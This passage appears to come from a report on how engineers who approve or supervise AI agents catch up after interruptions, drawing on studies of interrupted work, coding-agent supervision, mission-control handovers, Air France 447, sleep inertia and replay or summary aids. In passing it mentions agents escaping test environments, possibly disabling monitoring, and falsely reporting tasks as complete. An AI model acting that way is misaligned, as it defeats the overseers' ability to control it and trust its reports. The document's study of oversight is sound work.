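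The workers described reorienting themselves, though nobody timed it. Some said that when they forgot what they had been working on, they did something else until they remembered. One said that he often forgot what he had been testing and ran the same test again. Workers who had opened other windows in the meantime could struggle to remember even which document they had been using, as one would expect from the research on memory cues.

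### Other times that do not measure reorientation

Software researchers sometimes also use "resumption lag" to mean the time spent away from a task. *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Ruhe and Bauer, 2017) analysed 5,076 recorded tasks of 19 developers at a software company in Calgary. It defines resumption lag as the time between interrupting a task and resuming it, measured in days. The laboratory studies measure resumption lag from the end of the interruption.

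*A Visual Narrative Path from Switching to Resuming a Requirements Engineering Task* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Shymka and colleagues, 2017) reports that developers did not immediately resume 66% of the tasks they interrupted while working out what a piece of software should do, and never resumed 11%. Failing to return is riskier with an agent than with a document, because the agent may still be running.

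Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) write in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* that developers take 10–15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing bugs, and 30–60 minutes when working on architecture or security. They credit these times to a paper they cite as "Meyer et al. (2024)" and give its title as *Breaking the Flow*.

The paper with that title, by Ma, Huang and Leach, reports no recovery times, and none of its tasks concerned architecture or security. Without another source, the times attributed to it should not go into any estimate for approvers.

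Ma and colleagues had 20 computer science students write, interpret and review code in a room set up as an office. Messages popped up on the screen, and a student or a professor sometimes walked in with a question. The researchers timed each task as a whole and subtracted the time taken by visits, but not the time students spent reading and answering messages.

When students were interpreting code, a message that seemed to come from the head of the study added about 2 minutes and 45 seconds to a problem. That includes the time spent on the message, so reorientation took up only part of it. (The paper gives the same estimate for two different messages. One of them is probably a misprint, because it doesn't fit the significance level beside it.)

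Interruptions slowed students most on the easiest problem, adding 230 seconds and more than doubling their time. On the hardest problem, interruptions added only 24 seconds, which was not a reliable difference. Bui and Evangelopoulos's figures would suggest the opposite pattern. One explanation is that students on the hard problem had to keep rereading the code anyway, so an interruption added little extra time.

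But the study was small, and some of its results are hard to believe. In the code review task, students who saw an advertisement finished half an hour sooner if someone also walked in on them. The study suggests that an interruption can delay a student by a few minutes on a short exercise, but its estimates don't reliably show how that delay varies.

### What programmers do before they edit

Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber came closer to measuring reorientation by using recordings of programming sessions, which show how long a returning programmer takes to make her first edit. According to Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues, the study covered 86 programmers, who resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks in less than a minute. Students programming the simulated video recorder made their next click in under two seconds. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the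 contrast shows that laboratory times are a poor guide to work with a large hidden state.

Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues also summarise Parnin's findings on how programmers resume work. The methods depend on each programmer's habits, and several have a close equivalent for someone returning to an AI agent.

| What the programmer does | What she can recover | Equivalent for an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
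| Goes back to where she stopped | Her place in the work | Finding the last log entry she read |
| Rereads the assignment | The goal | Rereading the agent's instructions |
| Runs the program | How it behaves now | Checking the systems the agent has been using |
| Reads the change history | What changed, and in what order | Reading the record of the agent's actions |

Running the program is probably the quickest way for a programmer to check whether her understanding is still correct. If it crashes, she knows where to start looking. An engineer can't safely do the same with an agent that has just broken out of its test environment, because running it again might repeat the damage. She has to rely more on reading, which is slower and won't expose a misunderstanding the way a crash can.

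How a programmer leaves her work also affects her return. The online post *Programmer Interrupted* cites 2007 research by Iqbal for the claim that programmers often need at least seven minutes to go from holding a lot in memory to holding little. This is the time needed to reach a good stopping place, so it can't be used as an estimate of resumption time. An engineer called to an incident can rarely take seven minutes to finish what she is doing, so she will often leave her code in a state that is hard to pick up again.

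The post also says that programmers in an experiment by Fogarty least wanted to be interrupted during tasks such as editing code in several places at once, searching through it, and working out how data moves through a program. The last two closely resemble diagnosing an agent from its logs. If a colleague asks the engineer for an update while she is tracing how the agent got out, she may lose a chain of reasoning that isn't recorded in any log.

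### Why the first edit is a poor sign of understanding

A recording shows when a programmer edits her code but not when she understands it. Either can come first.

A programmer returning to a task may edit the code before she understands its current state. Programmers often add a line that prints a value because they don't know what the value is, and some leave a deliberate error in the code to show them where they stopped. Both edits help them find out what is going on. A programmer might also carry out a plan that a colleague's changes have made obsolete, in which case she has resumed promptly without knowing the current state of the work.

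A programmer may also understand the code long before she edits it. She could spend ten minutes choosing between two designs, or conclude that the code is correct and needs no edit. She might also answer an email first, which would add a delay unrelated to the program.

The same problem arises for approvers. An engineer might type a command within a minute of opening an agent's logs because she needs to know which machines it has reached. Half an hour later she may decide to let it run, which a recording would not show. An experimenter who timed her first command would underestimate how long she took to understand the situation, and one who waited for her to intervene would miss her decision. The experimenter would have to ask her what the agent was doing and what it would probably do next, as in the freeze probes.

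### Supervising a coding agent from a distance

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. People who supervise one have to catch up on work they didn't do. Several studies from 2026 describe how they do this.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers talked aloud as they worked and then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. Many distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While they monitored, they read its reasoning and watched the files change. While they waited, they planned the next task or started another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube.

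A developer who comes back from waiting is in two of the starting states that approvers can be in. She has to recall her own goal, like an interrupted worker, and she was also out of the loop while the agent took the steps. Some developers read for a bit and then turned to something else, repeatedly within a single run, so they would have had to catch up several times before the agent finished.

Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit threads. Among the quotations they collected from the first 30 threads, 366 were about reviewing finished work and only 73 were about monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about rather than how they spend their time, but they suggest that developers have a lot to say about catching up on finished work. Some developers described leaving agents to run for days.

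### What supervisors have to reconstruct

When developers review an agent's work, they mainly look for differences between what they asked for and what they got, so they have to remember what they intended, including parts they never wrote down. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture everything he wants, and that he only finds out how the agent filled the gaps when he looks at the result.

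They also have to find out what the agent assumed. In the Reddit threads, developers described agents that changed the success criteria partway through or added work outside the plan. One wrote that in a long session, an agent begins to build on its own earlier assumptions. A supervisor who reads only the last hour of such a session could find each step sensible and miss the earlier assumption that makes those steps wrong.

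A coding agent may delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions. The others might read every changed line when they return and still miss such actions.

A supervisor also cannot simply accept the agent's account. Of the developers surveyed, 41% often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts of it were missing or broken. Starting from an agent's summary therefore saves an engineer time only if she checks the claims her decision depends on.

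### How demanding developers find it

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the mental demand of ten supervision activities. The three that most often received one of the top two ratings are all parts of reorientation: making sense of code that was not their own (59%), following what had changed from one file, session or agent to the next (58%), and not knowing whether the output was right or finished (57%).

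Most developers (83%) also said that agents reduced their workload. Half of the developers reported a lighter workload and also rated at least five of the ten activities as very or extremely demanding. Both answers can be true because an agent can save a developer hours of typing but leave her with the harder work of understanding the result.

Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved an agent's code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks agreed slightly more, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show which caused which.

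Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or using the internet, without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Many actions are routine and don't need a close look, but a habit of approving them quickly leaves developers poorly prepared for an action that does.

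### How they keep track of work they did not write

Some developers try to avoid falling behind. In the threads that Park and colleagues studied, one developer described reading the code and talking to the agent while it worked. Others read the code afterwards to maintain their mental model of the program, or wrote the most difficult parts themselves because that forced them to understand what the agent was building.

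Many developers put more effort into planning. One gave the agent an outline of the program to fill in, partly to be sure of knowing the design. A detailed plan should shorten reorientation, because a returning supervisor can compare the result with something she already understands. But it could mislead her if the agent has departed from the plan and she doesn't check.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers reviewed an agent's work by comparing the output with the requirements, and 56% inspected the diff, a list of the lines that the agent added or removed. But 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Better interfaces might help.

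Shukla, Feng and Wang surveyed 21 engineers for *Hedwig* (2026). Nearly all were very experienced, yet 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted their agents to check in at key milestones. Less frequent check-ins would interrupt the engineers less, but each would probably take longer to answer well, because more would have happened since the last one.

### What these studies leave untimed

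Researchers have not yet measured how long a returning developer needs to understand an agent's run. Wu and colleagues and Shukla and colleagues relied on developers' self-reports. Park and colleagues watched people work, but to identify the stages of supervision rather than to time them.

If a survey had asked developers to estimate how long they take to reorient themselves, their answers might have been badly wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, when they had taken 19% longer. They also cite a study in which programmers using Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as people typed, spent about a fifth of their time checking its suggestions. That study measured time instead of relying on estimates, but the programmers were already working on the code when each suggestion appeared, so they weren't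 returning to it after a break.

Without measurements, designers may assume that catching up takes almost no time. Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent that learns when to consult its developer. They argue that failing to consult her is worse than consulting her unnecessarily, and they count an unnecessary check-in as two seconds of her time. If she has been doing something else while the agent worked, two seconds is long enough to press a key but not to find out what the agent wants to change and why, so she will either spend longer or approve something she doesn't understand.

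## Joining an incident that others have been handling

An engineer who answers a page about an unfamiliar AI agent may find that colleagues have already been working on the problem for an hour. She then has to catch up on both the agent's actions and her colleagues' work, including which explanations they have ruled out and what they have changed. She can ask them, but the person who knows most is probably also the busiest, and may be wrong about what is happening.

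### How mission control hands over a shift

NASA's space shuttle controllers had to bring the incoming controller up to date at every shift change. Patterson and Woods (2001) observed 16 of these handovers during one mission for *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*. They were interested in workplaces that keep few people on duty and call in experts when something goes wrong.

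The two shifts overlapped for an hour. According to Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998), a press release about the research, incoming controllers first read the logs and then questioned their predecessors intensely for about five minutes. They asked open questions, such as what was happening with a particular process. The answers included information a display could not show, such as that nobody knew why an event had occurred.

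In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compared these handovers with observations from three other kinds of control room. They put the typical update in mission control at ten minutes, perhaps because they counted more of the conversation.

| Setting | Typical update | What the incoming person checks for herself |
|---|---|---|
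| Shuttle mission control | 10 minutes | Displays, audio channels, recent log entries, flight plan |
| Nuclear power plants | 10–15 minutes | Control panels, alarms, recent log entries |
| Railway dispatching | 5–10 minutes | Wall displays, own screens, audio channels, recent log entries |
| Ambulance dispatching | 1–5 minutes | Map of ambulance positions, audio channels, and afterwards the log |

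Ambulance dispatchers probably need the least time because a map shows them where the ambulances are. The outgoing dispatcher mentions only what is wrong on the map or missing from it, such as a broken stretcher. Many of these handovers also covered a break, so the returning dispatcher had been away only briefly.

These figures count only the time spent in conversation, so they leave out the reading beforehand and any misunderstandings that people cleared up later. Incoming controllers also knew the spacecraft and the flight plan, and they arrived when they expected to. For an approver new to an equally complicated AI run, ten minutes is more likely too short than too long.

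A good update covers plans as well as facts. In one handover, an auxiliary power unit on the shuttle had a hydraulic leak, and the outgoing controller thought the crew should switch the unit off before re-entry. He passed on that position so his successor could defend it if someone reopened the question. An approver likewise needs to know what her colleagues want to do and why, because she will be consenting to their plan.

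Incoming controllers asked 75 questions in the 16 handovers. Only eight were meant to detect errors, for example by asking whether the other person knew something for sure. They used the rest to raise topics, ask for detail or confirm that they had understood. The counts don't show how many errors went undetected.

No one in any of the four settings repeated information back to confirm it. Mission control had two other safeguards: the outgoing controller stayed for the rest of the hour, and colleagues could overhear the update and correct it. An engineer briefed in a two-minute phone call has neither safeguard.

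Controllers sometimes chose not to hand over. An outgoing controller once kept responsibility for several extra hours while a problem with a power unit was still undiagnosed. An AI company could likewise leave the decision with the person who has followed the incident from the start, if she has the authority to make it and is not too tired.

### On-call experts who prepare before they are needed

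Mission control also had two people on call each day, each for 12 hours. Both had to attend a daily 15-minute update so they could take over quickly in an emergency. Other off-duty controllers occasionally called in to ask how their systems were doing. Patterson and Woods found that prior knowledge mattered greatly in the updates, and that controllers who missed one could be unprepared for what came next.

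Preparation matters more as an incident grows. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe a hydraulic leak that began minutes after a launch. The controllers in charge calculated that the leak was too slow to require an abort. To learn more about the fault, they changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units. Engineers and other controllers came to them with questions only after that, and NASA also called in more people.

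An expert who joined at that point had to learn about the leak, the calculation and the new plan, whereas someone who joined in the first minute had to understand only the leak. By then, the people already working on the problem also had less time to explain it. Mission control made catching up easier with voice loops, shared audio channels that let controllers follow each other's conversations, so many people knew about the leak before they had to deal with it.

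The engineers and controllers also held a series of meetings, in which they found and corrected errors in their assessment of the leak. Newcomers can therefore improve the diagnosis as well as slow it down.

An AI company could copy the daily updates, but an engineer responsible for 40 runs would spend ten hours a day on them at 15 minutes per update. She could follow a few of the riskiest runs this way, but she would still be a newcomer to the others.

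### What it costs a response team to bring someone in

Software outages are closer to AI incidents than shuttle flights are, since responders work remotely, read logs and talk in chat channels. Laura Maguire studied 62 of them at four organisations, as she explains in her conference talk Maguire (2020), *The Secret Lives of SREs*. (SREs are site reliability engineers, who keep online services running.)

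A 2019 article in ACM Queue gives a timed account of how one outage began. At 9:22 a.m., a user asked whether others were seeing errors, and an on-call engineer opened an incident. A minute later, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. In less than seven minutes, the responders had proposed eight explanations and investigated and discarded five. After ten minutes, there were ten responders.

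Someone who joined in the seventh minute would have had to learn all eight explanations and why five were wrong. Several people had investigated these in parallel, so one person repeating the work would probably need much longer than seven minutes. The timings are for people who were there from the start, and Maguire does not say how long latecomers took to catch up.

She does describe what it takes to bring in a newcomer. Someone has to notice that the team needs help, work out which skills are missing, find an available person who has them, and wait for a reply. Someone then has to prepare a status update and give the newcomer access to the tools. The newcomer may still be unable to join the call or get the audio to work. Each step is minor on an ordinary day, but in an outage it draws attention from the fault.

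Newcomers ask for a briefing, which interrupts the diagnosis, so some responders move to a private channel where they can work undisturbed. Maguire considers this a sensible response to overload and advises companies not to forbid it, but it cuts everyone else off from those responders' progress. An approver who follows only the official channel might base a decision on a theory that those responders have already abandoned.

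Newcomers could read the chat history instead of asking. It contains most of what they need, but they have to scroll through one long list to find the decisions and the explanations still under consideration. People with rare skills often join late, when the history is long and they have little time to read it.

Many companies appoint an incident commander, who directs the response and would be the natural person to brief an approver. Maguire found that the commander can become a bottleneck in a fast-moving incident, because they have to understand the problem and coordinate everyone at the same time. If every newcomer has to be briefed by the commander, briefings will be slowest when the incident is at its worst.

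Delay can also occur before anyone contacts the newcomer. The slides for Maguire's *How Many Is Too Much?* include the thoughts of a responder who needs help but doesn't want to wake anyone until she is sure. By waiting, she spares colleagues some false alarms, but she also uses up part of the time budget before the approver is called.

### The captain's return to the cockpit of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, describes the last few minutes second by second, including the captain's return from a rest break.

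He had nearly 11,000 flying hours. At about 2:00 he listened to the two copilots' handover briefing, which covered the turbulence they expected, and then left the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the airspeed readings became unreliable. The copilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The other copilot began calling the captain at 2:10:50, and he came in at about 2:11:42, 97 seconds into the emergency.

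| Time since his return | What was happening |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | About 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with the nose up and the engines near full power |
| Within seconds | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds, and all the recorded airspeeds become invalid |
| 20 seconds | One copilot says he has no more displays, and the other that they have no valid indications |
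| About 35 seconds | The copilot at the controls starts to lower the nose. The airspeeds then come back and the stall warning sounds again |
| 110 seconds | A copilot says they are about to reach 10,000 feet |
| 155 seconds | Automatic warnings of the approaching surface begin |
| 166 seconds | The recording ends |

The instruments still showed enough to identify the stall. An aircraft with its nose up and its engines near full power should not be falling at 10,000 feet per minute. But the captain would have had to combine these readings while others were missing or misleading. The altitude alone would have looked normal, because the aircraft had climbed and was now falling back through the altitude it was at when he left.

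The stall warning was especially hard for a newcomer to interpret. It stopped just after he arrived, although the aircraft was still stalled, and started again after the copilot correctly lowered the nose. Someone who had not heard it sound for most of the previous minute could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

The copilots' report to him at 20 seconds matched their displays at that moment, but it left out how they had got there. He needed to hear that they had lost their airspeed readings, climbed 3,000 feet and then had a continuous stall warning. Saying that takes about ten seconds, and the instruments in front of him would not have shown the whole sequence.

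The copilots could not have given the captain a correct diagnosis, because they did not have one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. *Flying* magazine quotes the BEA's finding that the pilots suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". If the captain had asked what was wrong and believed the answer, he might have been worse off than if he had asked only what had happened.

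He had less time to act than the 166 seconds left on the recording, because a pilot needs height to recover from a stall. The case does not show how long he would have needed to understand the situation, but it gives clear reason not to assume that an expert who arrives with two minutes left can make an informed decision.

An AI incident could mislead an approver in a similar way. If alerts about an agent stop just after she logs in, the agent may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have disabled the monitoring. She can't tell which from the current screen and would have to find out what happened just before the alerts stopped.

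### Being woken by the page

If the page wakes the engineer, she will be groggy and think less clearly at first, an effect called sleep inertia. According to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* (2020), it typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, but in some studies performance did not level off for two hours, even after a full night's sleep.

*A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (2023) gives a wider range for sleep inertia, from minutes to two hours. The effects are strongest immediately after waking, and are worse for people who wake between about 3 and 5 a.m., wake from deep sleep, or have slept too little beforehand. All three could easily apply to an engineer in the middle of a week on call.

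Estimates of how long sleep inertia lasts vary partly because it affects some abilities more than others. *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* (2013) reported effects lasting well over two hours after a 6.5-hour night. But alertness suffered much more than thinking, and easier tasks suffered more than the most demanding one. An engineer who still feels groggy after an hour may therefore be reasoning fairly well.

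Short naps seem to cause little sleep inertia. *Influence of mid-afternoon nap duration and sleep parameters on memory encoding* (2023) found none after a 10-minute nap but some slowing after naps of 30 and 60 minutes. The captain of Air France 447 had been away for only about ten minutes, so even if he had fallen asleep, sleep inertia was probably not his main difficulty.

Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022), in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, tested whether people are more easily swayed just after waking. They phoned 104 students and university staff, half between 2:30 and 4:00 at night and half at the same times in the afternoon. Everyone then immediately filled in an online questionnaire, with questions such as the population of Rome and what to offer for a car. Each of these questions came with a number, and a higher number led to higher answers in seven of eight tasks, an effect psychologists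 call anchoring.

The people who had just woken up felt sleepier and said they had put in less effort, but the numbers influenced them no more than they influenced the afternoon group. However, Frech and colleagues also cite an experiment in which junior officers who handled a simulated crisis early in the morning made markedly worse decisions than those who handled one during the day. Diagnosing an AI incident is much more like handling that crisis than like guessing the population of Rome.

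Sleep inertia fades while an approver is logging in and reading, so its full 15 to 30 minutes should not be added to her reorientation time. But she will get less out of those first minutes. Under a limit like OpenAI's 30 minutes, typical sleep inertia would last at least half the available time.

### Relying on a briefing or checking independently

A briefing is quick because it gives the newcomer conclusions without the work behind them. If a conclusion is wrong, she accepts the error and has no particular reason to look for it. In Maguire's outage, a newcomer who accepted that five explanations were wrong would have had only three left to consider. But if the responders had discarded the correct explanation by mistake, she would have begun by investigating only wrong ones.

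Investigating alone avoids this but takes longer, and the agent may keep running in the meantime. She also misses information that is hard to get any other way. For example, if she sees that a network connection has closed, she may not be able to tell from the logs whether the agent or a colleague closed it.

A briefing can also make an approval look better founded than it is. Suppose one responder investigates an alert and advises that the run can continue, as happened at OpenAI on June 27, and an approver agrees after hearing his reasons. Only the responder has looked at the evidence, so the approver adds little protection unless she checks something herself.

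Patterson and colleagues cite research showing that people with a fresh perspective are better at detecting fixation errors, in which a team sticks to a diagnosis despite evidence against it. A newcomer may lose that advantage if she hears the team's diagnosis first. For example, if a colleague tells her that the alarm is 95% likely to be false, she may anchor on that estimate. This is only a plausible extension of the findings of Frech and colleagues, who studied quantities and prices rather than diagnoses.

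One possible compromise is to follow the mission control routine. Incoming controllers looked at the displays and logs before asking questions, so they could notice when an answer didn't match what they had seen. An engineer could spend her first few minutes the same way, then ask her colleagues what has happened and what they have done, and only then ask what they think is wrong. Patterson and colleagues did not test how well any of the handover routines worked, so the case for this order rests on reasoning and on its use by experienced controllers.

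She doesn't need to check everything herself. If her decision depends on whether the agent has reached any outside systems, she should look at the network records, but she can take her colleagues' word for when the run began.

Sometimes nobody can brief the newcomer. A remote operator who connects to a stuck, empty automated car can't ask a driver what happened, so she has to rely on the cameras and whatever the car's software reports. She can take her time if the car has stopped somewhere safe, but not if it is blocking a junction. An engineer is in a similar position when nobody has been watching an agent and the only summary available is the agent's own.

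An experiment could measure this trade-off by giving engineers the same recorded incident with no briefing, an accurate briefing, or a briefing with one serious error. Freeze probes at different times would show how many minutes a briefing saves and how often people catch the error. The handover studies timed conversations, and Maguire's account times the start of a response, so neither provides those figures.

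For now, the approver can decide how far to rely on what she hears by considering the consequences of each option. She can order a harmless pause based on a briefing alone. If her colleagues recommend letting the agent continue, an error in the briefing could do far more damage, so she should check the facts behind that advice before she agrees.

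## Replays, change logs and summaries that speed up reorientation

An engineer who returns to a running agent may have nobody to brief her, but a computer can record what happened while she was away. Designers have built several kinds of display that use such records to help people catch up. One display cut recovery time by about two-thirds in an experiment, but in another experiment two displays made people slower.

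### What each kind of aid supplies

| Aid | What it supplies | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the missed period | Events in order, in the place where they happened | Watch it and pick out what matters |
| List or timeline of changes | What changed, and when | Work out what the changes mean |
| Saved view of the state at departure | What she last saw | Compare it with the present |
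| Written summary | Someone's interpretation of events | Check that it is right and complete |

The first two aids help people detect changes without scanning the whole display. With a saved view, they don't have to remember the old scene. Programmers already have a similar aid in the diff, which also compares the two versions for them. Only the summary includes an interpretation of events, so it can save the most time, but it can also mislead people about the whole situation.

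### Replaying the missed period

Catching up by watching a replay takes time. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) discusses a replay tool that St. John and colleagues had tested with people monitoring aircraft. The replay typically slowed their recovery, and a written list of events helped them more. The replay tool didn't highlight events or let people choose which ones to watch.

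Scott and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, rerouting them around threats. Six times, they had to go to another room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. When they returned, some students had a timeline of event icons and could click one to see the drone map as it was when that event happened. Others could also play back a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. The rest had neither aid, but everyone had a message log with critical events in red.

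Students with either kind of replay noticed 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without. They did not recover reliably faster, but they tended to be quicker when the situation was complex, especially if their replay only let them jump from event to event. Scott and colleagues think the animated replay was slower because students had to sit through the uneventful periods between events.

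When the right decision was simple, students with an aid tended to take longer. They usually checked the timeline first, while the others glanced at the map or the messages and acted. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, but used the drone status icons only to fill in a report afterwards.

These results are only suggestive because they come from nine students in three groups. Scott and colleagues call the improvement in simple decisions significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is slightly above even their lenient threshold of 0.1.

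At ten times normal speed, a two-minute absence takes 12 seconds to replay, but an agent's eight-hour overnight run would take 48 minutes. An engineer would have to jump between events marked with icons, so a person or a program must first choose which events to mark.

### Timelines of important events

In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) found that an interactive timeline helped people supervising a simulated drone mission recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. Earlier tests of this kind of timeline suggest the benefit depends on the conditions.

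*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) describes a test in which 12 participants each commanded a team whose drones looked for threats along a convoy's route. Half had a timeline on a tablet, next to three large wall screens. The timeline showed attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes scheduled too late to protect the convoy, and changes in communication links.

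After one-minute interruptions, the timeline did not reliably speed up recovery or improve decisions. Participants with military training took 25 seconds longer on average with the timeline, while the others took about one second longer. Only two people clicked on it. Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the wall. Nearly all said they had compared the map with their memory of it, which suggests that a saved view of the old map might have been useful.

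In *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, Sasangohar (2009) tested the timeline again with harder missions, two-minute interruptions and more thorough training. Each of the 24 participants did one mission with the timeline and one without.

This time they recovered in 9.8 seconds on average with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it. They also made better decisions with it, whether only one action would work or they had to choose the best of several. All 24 used the timeline, and half said they used it only after interruptions.

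The most likely explanation for the different results is that memory was enough after one minute away from an easy mission but not after two minutes away from a hard one. Sasangohar changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

The tablet's position seems to have mattered less than participants thought. In Sasangohar's second experiment, 14 people used both the separate timeline and one built into the main map. Most preferred the built-in version, but it made no overall difference to their speed or accuracy. It seemed to help with complex decisions but slow people down on simple ones.

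The timeline worked well partly because its designers knew which events would matter. They chose four kinds of event that were directly relevant to the commander's decisions, then tested people on those decisions. An AI company could do the same for dangers it expects, such as an agent using a new password or contacting an outside address. But an agent might do something nobody thought to include, and the engineer could then mistakenly conclude from an empty timeline that nothing had gone wrong.

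### Marking what has changed

A simpler aid marks changes on the display itself. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested one with 22 students who supervised a simulated system for holding a ship in position.

The students watched nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. The right choice depended on both the current readings and how they had changed. In half the scenarios, another task took the students away for about two minutes before the alarm. In half the scenarios, an arrow appeared and stayed beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly.

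| Condition | Correct responses | Time to a correct response | Rated effort (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67.3 |
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 49.6 |
| Not interrupted, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 52.7 |

After an interruption, the arrows brought accuracy back to about its normal level but recovered only 2.5 of the 12 seconds lost. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows helped students detect changes but not recall what they had been doing. Another possible reason for the remaining delay is that uninterrupted students had already done some of the reasoning when the alarm sounded, while interrupted students had to start it then, even with the arrows.

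The gain in accuracy matters more to an approver than the 2.5 seconds. Measuring only speed would have shown almost no benefit from the arrows.

Van der Kleij and colleagues also conclude that the arrows increased workload for students who had not been interrupted. The evidence is weak, because the difference is about 3 points on a 150-point scale and they report no test of it. The drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% was not statistically reliable. But students complained afterwards that the arrows annoyed them and gave them more to look at when they were already following the readings.

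### Why some aids make people slower

The ship-defence experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues gives better evidence that an aid can do harm. In it, 21 students worked without an aid, 21 had a temporal display that showed when each aircraft would reach the ship, and 20 had a table that recorded every change to every aircraft.

After a 24-second interruption, students made their first click in 2.1 seconds without an aid, 2.6 seconds with the change table and 3.0 seconds with the temporal display. Catching up would have made the longer lag worthwhile, but during the first three seconds students looked at the table only about 4% of the time and at the temporal display about 6%. They also moved their eyes between parts of the screen less often than students without an aid.

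Students with the temporal display defended the ship less well than students without an aid, whether or not they were interrupted. Students with the change table also tended to do worse, though the difference was not quite reliable, and they reported a higher mental load.

Hodgetts and colleagues think that just deciding whether to look at an aid takes attention, and that overloaded students may have focused on one part of the radar. Both aids were also hard to use. The table mixed important changes with trivial ones, so students had little reason to expect anything useful in it. On the temporal display, the size of a rectangle represented an aircraft's speed, and size is easy to misread.

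The change table had little chance to help in the experiment, because nothing critical happened while the students were away. But in the ship-positioning simulation, the right answer often depended on a change that happened while the student was away. An aid seems to be worth having when it shows something important that people can't see on the main display.

The two teams give nearly opposite advice about when to show an aid. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing it just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and bringing it back gradually. Van der Kleij and colleagues found a benefit only after interruptions, and they suggest showing the aid when people need it. The second approach suits an approver better in most cases. She is usually trying to understand a situation over several minutes, whereas the students defending the ship had to keep making quick decisions.

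### Summaries written by AI

A person who reads a list of changes still has to work out what they mean. A language model can write that interpretation. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, Momeni and Hoeber (2026) tested whether such interpretations help people return to a research task after a week.

In one study, 36 computer science students researched security problems in internet routing. In the first session, they searched for 10 minutes and spent 5 minutes organising what they had saved. Half wrote their own notes. The other half had short AI summaries of their saved sources, with a citation for each point. These students could correct any point or ask the system to check it against its source.

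A week later, the students with AI summaries took an average of 55 seconds from opening their workspace to making a new search, while those with notes took 95 seconds. They also rated the system's support for resuming the task higher, at 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.56. The students who wrote notes had only five minutes to write them, which may have put them at a disadvantage. No group returned without an aid, so the experiment doesn't show how much time a summary saves compared with having nothing.

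Momeni and Hoeber looked at the students' first action, a new search, and also at what the students understood. At the end of the second session, while their workspace was still open, the students wrote down what they had learned.

| | AI summaries | Own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts described correctly | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Connections made between concepts | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The students with AI summaries covered more of the topic but made fewer connections between ideas, probably because writing notes had made the other students put ideas together. An approver reading a summary might similarly learn that the agent installed a network tool and contacted an outside address, but never ask whether it installed the tool in order to contact that address.

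In the second session, the students also corrected an average of 2.1 summary claims that had no basis in the cited source. The summaries came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors. But these students had chosen the sources themselves and had plenty of time to check them, unlike an engineer new to an incident.

Nothing in the workspace had changed during the week, so the summaries only had to remind students of what they had already found. A summary of an agent's run would also have to report events the engineer hasn't seen.

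### Picking up a conversation

AI can also condense a conversation that someone has had to leave. In *Souffleur*, Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) built a phone display for people who talk to an AI assistant while doing something else. It replaces the transcript with a stack of short topic names, each with a few words on what the person has decided or what is still open.

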